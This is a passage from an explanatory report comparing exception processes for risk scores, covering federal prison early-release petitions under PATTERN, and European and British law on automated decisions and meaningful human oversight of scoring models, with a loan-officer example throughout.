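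A national board already reviews exception requests for children who need heart transplants. According to *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*, the transplant system created the board in June 2021 after exceptions had varied widely between hospitals and regions, and the variation between hospitals has since narrowed for the most urgent status.

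### Petitions in federal prisons

Under the First Step Act of 2018, many federal prisoners can earn time credits toward an early move to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. A tool called PATTERN rates each prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. Prisoners who stay at minimum or low risk can generally use their credits without special permission. Those at medium or high risk also earn credits but can use them only if the warden approves a petition.

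The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act of 2018* (2023) sets out the procedure. The prisoner hands in a form at a regular review meeting, and the unit manager sends the warden a request with the staff's recommendation. To approve it, the warden has to find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, is unlikely to reoffend and has made a good-faith effort to lower the risk. This effort must include three years without a disciplinary offense and, if staff have assigned a residential program, completing at least one in the past five years. The warden ordinarily has to consult the regional director before approving a request, but not before refusing one.

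Under the rules, a prisoner with a medium or high PATTERN rating is also ordinarily unsuitable for early transfer. These prisoners have to petition because of their rating, and the same rating then counts against them.

GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors, reports that the Bureau received 304 petitions between February 2023 and February 2025 and approved 36 of them (12 percent), all from medium-risk prisoners. About 25,000 medium- and high-risk prisoners were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024, so there was roughly one petition for every 80 of them and one approval for every 700. Many of them had probably not yet earned enough credits to use, so the petition rate among prisoners with a reason to petition must be higher than one in 80, though nobody seems to have published that rate.

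Staff at all four prisons GAO visited said petitions fail because prisoners don't meet the legal criteria. The criteria are hard to meet. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2024) states that 77.5 percent of men with a high rating reoffended within three years, counting any new arrest or return to federal custody. To conclude that one of these men will more likely than not avoid reoffending, a warden needs evidence that is at least 3.4 times as common among men who don't reoffend as among those who do (77.5 / 22.5). Three years without misconduct and a completed program may not be enough, because PATTERN already counts both misconduct and completed programs. The petition rules therefore largely require facts that are already in the score, whereas a hospital requesting an exception for a liver patient has to explain what the score leaves out.

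A prisoner can also try to lower their risk rating. GAO notes that a medium-risk prisoner who completes ten or more of certain programs may drop to low or minimum risk and no longer need a petition. Some people who deserve an exception may leave early this way, and the 36 approvals don't include them.

Records of petitions are poor. The Justice Department's report counts the prisoners who can earn credits, but its account of the credits has no figures on petitions. The Bureau's central database records successful petitions but not refusals. GAO got its totals from the six regional offices, only some of which record the reasons for decisions.

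### Why the answers differ so much

| | Liver exceptions | Prison petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Hospital staff, who may file such requests often | The prisoner, then a unit manager |
| Who gains from approval | The patient and the hospital | The prisoner |
| Who suffers if approval is a mistake | A patient lower on the list, whom the reviewers can't identify | A crime victim, and perhaps the warden who signed |
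| What the published criteria do | Describe illnesses that the score underrates | Treat the score as a reason to refuse |
| What happens if nobody decides | The request succeeds after 21 days | The prisoner stays in prison |

Both systems publish their criteria, so publication alone doesn't make approval likely. What the criteria require and who has to meet them matter more. A hospital learns from earlier cases which requests succeed, and can hold back the rest or explain them better next time. A prisoner can petition only once, without help. Some of the gap between 81 and 12 percent may therefore come from the quality of the requests rather than the strictness of the reviewers.

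Blame probably matters a great deal. A reviewer who refuses a liver request may learn that a particular patient died, while the harm from a wrong approval falls on a stranger. A warden risks more blame for approving. If a prisoner commits a crime after early release, everyone can see who approved the petition and that the official tool had advised against it, but nobody can tell when a prisoner who was refused would have done no harm. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model becomes too strict for the same reason.

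Two systems are too few to separate these causes properly. But the liver system changed its reviewers, criteria and scores without changing who makes the request or who takes the blame, and reviewers still turned down only 24 percent of first requests. Better criteria alone would therefore probably not bring the two approval rates close together. Australia will face the same choices with its planned route for exceptional home-care cases, starting with whether the frail person or the assessor has to make the request.

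The default outcome when nobody acts is easier to change than blame. Under the regional boards, 195 first requests in two years got a score because the time limit ran out, compared with only 6 under the national board. A prison system could hardly release people by default, but it could send a petition to the regional director if the warden does not answer within 30 days.

### When an exception should become part of the model

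If many people request exceptions for the same reason, the model probably omits a factor it could include. The OPTN (2020) drew on an analysis of recent requests, medical research and a 2006 conference for its guidance on adult exceptions. Patients who meet a fixed criterion and accept the standard score no longer need a reviewer. In September 2020 the system extended automatic approval to every liver-cancer extension that meets the standard criteria. The system automatically approved 69 percent of all extensions in the period Foutz studied, compared with 26 percent before. Automatic approval leaves reviewers more time for unusual cases and gives similar patients the same score.

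A high approval rate isn't enough reason to build an exception into the rules. The regional boards approved about 90 percent of the requests they handled while cancer patients were getting too many points. An automatic rule with the same points would have made the error permanent. Rule-makers also have to check how many points the exception should carry, by finding patients without an exception who face the same risk. Before 2019, cancer patients with scores of 29 to 32 dropped out about as often as other patients with scores of 15 to 28, so their exceptions were worth several points too many.

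Other exceptions should stay with reviewers. If reviewers approve half of the requests that give a certain reason, and the patients they approve turn out to be in more danger than those they refuse, the reviewers are using information that a simple rule would leave out.

A prison petition can correct a mistake about one person, but it is a very slow way to correct a flaw in PATTERN itself. The Justice Department found that the tool's general version overpredicts reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and that this overprediction had grown worse for Black prisoners. If such an error wrongly put 1,000 people at medium risk, a process that approves 18 petitions a year would take more than 50 years to reach them all. Changing the thresholds between risk levels can move them all at once. The department changed the thresholds in May 2022, partly to reduce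 racial gaps, and is also exploring whether the tool could predict new convictions instead of arrests.

The Bureau could use refused petitions to improve PATTERN if it kept them. Most of the people behind the 268 petitions it did not approve will eventually leave prison, so the Bureau could compare their reoffending rate with PATTERN's predictions. With 268 people, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. If they reoffended 20 points less often than predicted, the Bureau would have reason to think wardens had been too strict, and could look in the petitions for facts that PATTERN should take into account.

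## What the law counts as a human decision

The loan officer signs the caterer's $40,000 credit line, but the model and the policy table ruled out the other $20,000 before she opened the file. European data-protection law treats automated decisions differently from human ones. If the refusal of the larger amount counts as automated, the caterer may be entitled to an explanation and a review by a person.

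### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it changes their legal position or affects them about as seriously. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes an earlier French law, from 1978, that barred courts from assessing someone's behavior by automated processing alone.

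An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". In 2017 the EU's data-protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token review, so a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every score. But the article covers only automated processing. An officer who adds up a paper points table by hand is probably outside it, even if she has no more freedom to depart from the total than she would from an automated score.

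### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

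In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges found the term "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was plainly automated, and it affected OQ significantly because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is insufficient.

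The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judges did not examine how carefully bank staff reviewed applications. They applied the word "solely" to the score, which no person produces, and considered the staff only to determine how far the score decided the outcome. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* therefore reads the judgment as covering banks where people take part but follow the score almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the holding depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. If banks had granted a third of the loans despite poor scores, the same score might not have counted as a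 decision.

This test has the same weakness as an override rate. It can't distinguish a bank whose officers study every file and agree with the score from one whose officers never open a file, because both issue the same refusals. But applicants can't tell which kind of bank refused them and need the explanation in either case, which supports the court's approach.

### How courts and regulators have applied it

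German courts disagreed about what an applicant has to prove. The Leipzig Regional Court accepted an abstract risk that the score would be decisive, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Another court of first instance awarded €3,000 in damages, reasoning that in highly automated mass business a negative SCHUFA result almost always leads to a refusal. Appeal courts required more. In June 2025 the Nuremberg court held that a mere possibility of influence does not suffice (OLG Nürnberg, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). A month later, the Munich court expected claimants to show a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

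Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question on October 21, 2026, when it overturned the judgments in four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) says that a consumer's right to fuller information depends on whether the company bases its decision decisively on the score. According to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), SCHUFA need not disclose more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on evidence. Beata Hubrig objects to the rulings in her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts", 2026), and warns against dismissing them as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing its old model.

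Applicants seldom know how a bank reached its decision, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. A written rule that officers may not lend more than the score permits would make an applicant's case easier, because the applicant would need little other evidence that the score was decisive.

In a second case, C-203/22, the CJEU held in February 2025 that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the organization actually applied. An organization that wants to protect a trade secret must take that claim to a regulator or court and can't just refuse to answer. The Wiesbaden court then rejected the Hessian regulator's view that SCHUFA had disclosed enough, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

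Some regulators have gone beyond requiring explanations. In September 2025, the Austrian authority prohibited the credit bureau KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's score for automated decisions without that person's consent, as datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. The Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically blocking drivers' accounts, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

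### Whether a right to escalate is enough

Article 22 protects people, not companies, so suppose the caterer lives in Germany and runs the business in her own name. The bank uses its own model, so one organization both calculates the score and decides, which makes the case simpler than OQ's.

The offer of $40,000 is a human decision if the officer read the file and could have offered less. The refusal of the other $20,000 is less clearly one. Under a hard limit no person considered it, so a court could well call it solely automated. The bank might reply that a smaller credit line is less serious than an outright refusal of credit, which the GDPR gives as an example of a significant effect.

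If the officer can take the request to a committee, the answer depends on what she and the committee do:

- The officer sends up the hospital contract, and the committee reads it and says no. People made that decision.
- The officer reads the contract and concludes that it is too weak to justify asking. She couldn't have granted $60,000 herself, but her judgment could have changed the outcome, so there is a good argument that a person was involved.
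- The officer never thinks about a larger amount, because nobody at her branch sends anything to the committee. The model's figure then settled the matter, whatever the lending manual allows.

A right to escalate therefore doesn't by itself take the decision outside Article 22. Suppose 1,000 customers a year want more than their maximum. If 10 of them get it, the maximum decides 99 percent of these cases, which is close to the "almost all" in OQ's case, though the CJEU set no percentage. If the committee approves 200, the bank can argue much more credibly that the model's figure is not decisive.

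The caterer's right to human intervention is separate from human involvement in the bank's decision. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, distinguishes involvement, which happens while the organization is deciding, from intervention, a review that the person can request afterwards. An automated decision is still automated even if the person can request a later review. European guidance quoted by the ICO requires the reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". A bank does not meet this requirement if it sends the caterer's complaint back to the same officer, who still cannot authorize more than $40,000.

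### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and decide in any situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk uses include assessing an individual's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The creditworthiness category doesn't cover models that score only companies, and the Act doesn't cover systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

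An officer who needs permission to exceed $40,000 can only ask someone else to reverse the output. But Article 14 gives the power to reverse it to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", whom the bank chooses. Article 26 requires the bank to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but otherwise leaves it free to organize its own staff. If the bank assigns oversight to the regional manager or the committee, the wording doesn't seem to require that the officer have the power too.

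That reading satisfies the text only if the cases that need correcting reach the overseer. Suppose the model sets 60 maximums too low in a year, and officers notice 30 of these and escalate 10. Even a manager with full authority and perfect judgment can correct only those 10, and it is hard to call the other 50 effectively overseen. A bank that reserves the override for managers should therefore have to show that officers can easily escalate cases, or let the managers see a sample of the cases that nobody escalated.

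It is also unclear what counts as the output. If it is the score of 672, the software can let every officer disregard it while the bank's lending rules still forbid a loan above $40,000. The supplier has then built a system that people can override, but the bank prevents its officers from doing so. Article 14 mainly governs how the supplier designs the system, so only the duty in Article 26 to assign overseers with real authority addresses the bank's restriction.

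These duties do not bind banks yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

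Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with provisions that took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A bank may now leave most credit decisions to a model, though tighter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. It must tell customers about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

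These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The Act does not define the phrase, though ministers may do so by regulation. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An escalation route that nobody uses might therefore be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. The phrase "meaningful human involvement", which applies to everyone else, suggests that someone must actually take part.

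ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March, lists what a person should have to be meaningfully involved in a decision, including training, an understanding of the relevant data, and "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The person must be involved in every decision before the organization applies it, so spot checks are not enough. Someone who only enters data for the system does not count. By these standards, an assessor using Australia's home-care tool would not be meaningfully involved in setting the funding level.

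The loan officer meets the ICO's list of criteria for amounts up to $40,000. Above that, she has no authority to change the decision, and the regional manager, who does, sees only the cases she refers. Many refusals of larger amounts would therefore look solely automated. The bank can answer that the list is not meant to be exhaustive and that the officer and the manager satisfy it together. That answer is reasonable if the officer seriously considers whether to refer each case.

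The bank might also argue that the model made no decision, because managers wrote the policy table. The draft exempts systems that only apply a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But the caterer's maximum depends on an evaluation of her personal information, and the ICO treats a similar assessment of would-be tenants as a decision.

When the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that organizations tend to overestimate how much humans are involved in their decisions. Most employers in *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their scoring tools only supported decisions. In one case study, a manager reviews candidates rated green and glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although the same manager made human decisions about the green candidates. At a lender, the same officer could likewise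 handle both kinds of decision.

The Act also gives employers and banks a reason to keep a person in the process, since the safeguards don't apply if that person's involvement counts as meaningful. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that this encourages token reviewers, and that a reviewer can introduce new bias. Their evidence for the second point is weaker than they suggest. They cite Angelova and colleagues for the claim that most lenders' overrides are no better than random, but that study was about bail judges. They still propose a sensible remedy, which is for reviewers to record why they agreed or disagreed with a prediction. This would leave at least some trace of the officer who saw the hospital contract and didn't mention it.

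The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission, a new body, took over the ICO's work on September 30, 2026, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these laws assume that a suitably placed person can catch a model's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies, some of which restrict decisions made solely by machines, some of which require that staff keep their discretion, and some of which try to make human input meaningful, for instance by requiring explanations. Green argues that research gives little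 support to any of these approaches. People often follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations do not reliably help.

He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency can answer critics of a dubious tool by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. The promise of oversight makes the tool acceptable without making it safer, and if something goes wrong, people focus on the employee instead of the agency or the supplier.

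Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. If staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a model's limit, the agency would have to test beforehand whether staff notice wrong limits and whether supervisors let them correct the errors. Australia's department did not publish such a test before it removed the assessors' override.

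One answer to Green is that people do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several other roles, such as slowing a process down, taking responsibility, or treating the affected person with respect. They want lawmakers to specify which role the human is meant to play. An officer who listens to the caterer may be worth having even if she seldom improves on the model's decisions, although being listened to does little for a customer who wanted the money.

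The evidence on accuracy is also more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny's screeners investigated more of the families whose scores were wrongly low, and risk managers at a European bank cut mortgage defaults substantially. These results don't refute his proposal, which allows human oversight wherever evidence supports it, but they do count against assuming that oversight will fail.

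A more serious problem is that Green places the burden of proof on the algorithm, while nobody requires evidence that unaided staff decide well. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study mostly did worse than a simple points system, so a strict approval process could keep poor human decisions in place for years. A review before launch also can't anticipate later changes, such as a new hospital contract, so even a well-tested limit needs someone who can be told about them.

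### Blame without control

Green's worry about blame draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, because blame falls on the nearest person even if that person had little control. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators, but an indicator light had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

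The coordinators at naviHealth similarly risked discipline if a patient needed more days than nH Predict had forecast, although they couldn't change the forecast or the patient's recovery. An Australian assessor may have to defend a funding level to a family although she had no power over it. If the caterer's business fails for lack of credit, the file will show the officer's signature below the $40,000 figure.

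Staff can fairly be held responsible for entries they were able to check, but not for the weights a model gives those entries or for a limit they were forbidden to exceed. The officer who changed a customer's debts from €23,000 to €10,000 did so knowingly, and a bank is right to hold such an officer responsible. An assessor who truthfully records that a husband provides good care today is not at fault if the algorithm then sets the funding too low.

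A tool can also shield people from blame, as lenient recommendations seem to have done for Kentucky's judges. A soft limit similarly shields an employee who stays within it. A hard limit leaves her no choice, but she may still have to face the complaints.

### Authority, information, time and freedom from penalty

The legal texts and the critics largely agree on what a person needs in order to decide. *Authority* means she can change the result or reliably reach someone who will consider changing it. *Information* covers the facts of the case and the model's weaknesses. *Time* is the least developed requirement. The ICO's draft deals mostly with when the person gets involved, though the ICO recognizes in its recruitment findings that managers with too many applications stop reading them. *Freedom from penalty* appears in earlier British guidance. Reviewers should be confident that they won't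 be penalized for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

The same tests are useful outside the countries where these laws apply.

| Person | Authority | Information | Time | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer with the caterer's file | Up to $40,000, then she must ask | Has read the hospital contract | Eleven other files open | Expects trouble from the committee |
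| Bail judge in Angelova and colleagues' study | Full | A written report, and usually no questions | Hearings of under five minutes | May face blame for a release that goes wrong |
| Polish job counselor | Could change the profile | Interviewed the person | About five minutes per interview | Software warned that it recorded changes |
| Care coordinator at naviHealth | Could approve more days | Followed the patient's progress | Unclear | Risked dismissal for missing the target |
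| Australian home-care assessor | None over the funding level | Interviews the person at length | Enough for a full assessment | Department may report an improper override to her employer |

Strength on one test doesn't make up for failure on another. The judges had little chance to learn anything, so their full authority wasn't enough. The Australian assessor learns a great deal but can't act on it.

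An organization can check each point without waiting for a court. It can check whether the employee has authority by looking for recent cases in which her disagreement changed the result. It can check whether she has enough information by asking her to explain what the model leaves out. To see whether she has enough time, it can compare the number of files she handles with the time each one needs. An officer who handles 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each, so a 90-minute exception memo takes up the time for eight other customers. The organization can check for penalties by comparing the pay and evaluations of staff who often disagree with the model to those of colleagues who rarely do.

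An officer who is protected from penalty must still be accountable in some way. EU banking rules require banks to track how each person's overrides perform, and an officer whose exceptions keep failing should lose some discretion. But the bank should judge her on the loans she wrongly kept at the limit as well as those she wrongly took above it. If only the loans above the limit can hurt her career, she will learn not to ask for exceptions.
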